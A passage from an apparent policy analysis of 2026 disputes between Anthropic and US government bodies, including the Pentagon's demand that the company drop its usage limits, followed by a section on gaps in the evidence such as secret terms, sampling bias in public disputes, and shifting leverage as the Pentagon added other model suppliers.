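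Anthropic's two disputes suggest a limit to this method. The June commitments mostly extended work the company already did and fit its public support for government testing, whereas the Pentagon wanted it to abandon limits it had publicly defended. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have given up those limits to get Fable 5 back, because Lutnick is not known to have asked it to.

### Gaps in the evidence

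Three of the four scored disputes happened in the United States in 2026 under the same administration, and two involved Anthropic. The company is unusual because its founders can outvote outside investors and it has built its reputation on safety. A developer that answered to ordinary shareholders might have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Another administration might have only cancelled the contract, as Ball recommended.

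The governments and companies have also kept important terms secret. Neither the full June commitments nor the White House framework for new models has been published. When a product returns to the market, outsiders often cannot see what the developer gave up for it, so an apparent compromise may have been a near-total victory for one side.

Public disputes are probably a poor sample of all disputes, because some cases don't appear in court records or news reports unless somebody leaks them. A developer may quietly accept a government's demand, and missing such cases would make governments look weaker than they are. Officials may also drop a plan because they need the developer too much, and missing those cases would make developers look weaker than they are.

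The balance of power can change from one dispute to the next. In February the Pentagon had one leading model on its classified networks, and by October it had several from other suppliers. If it gave one of those suppliers the same ultimatum, that company would start with much less leverage than Anthropic had.
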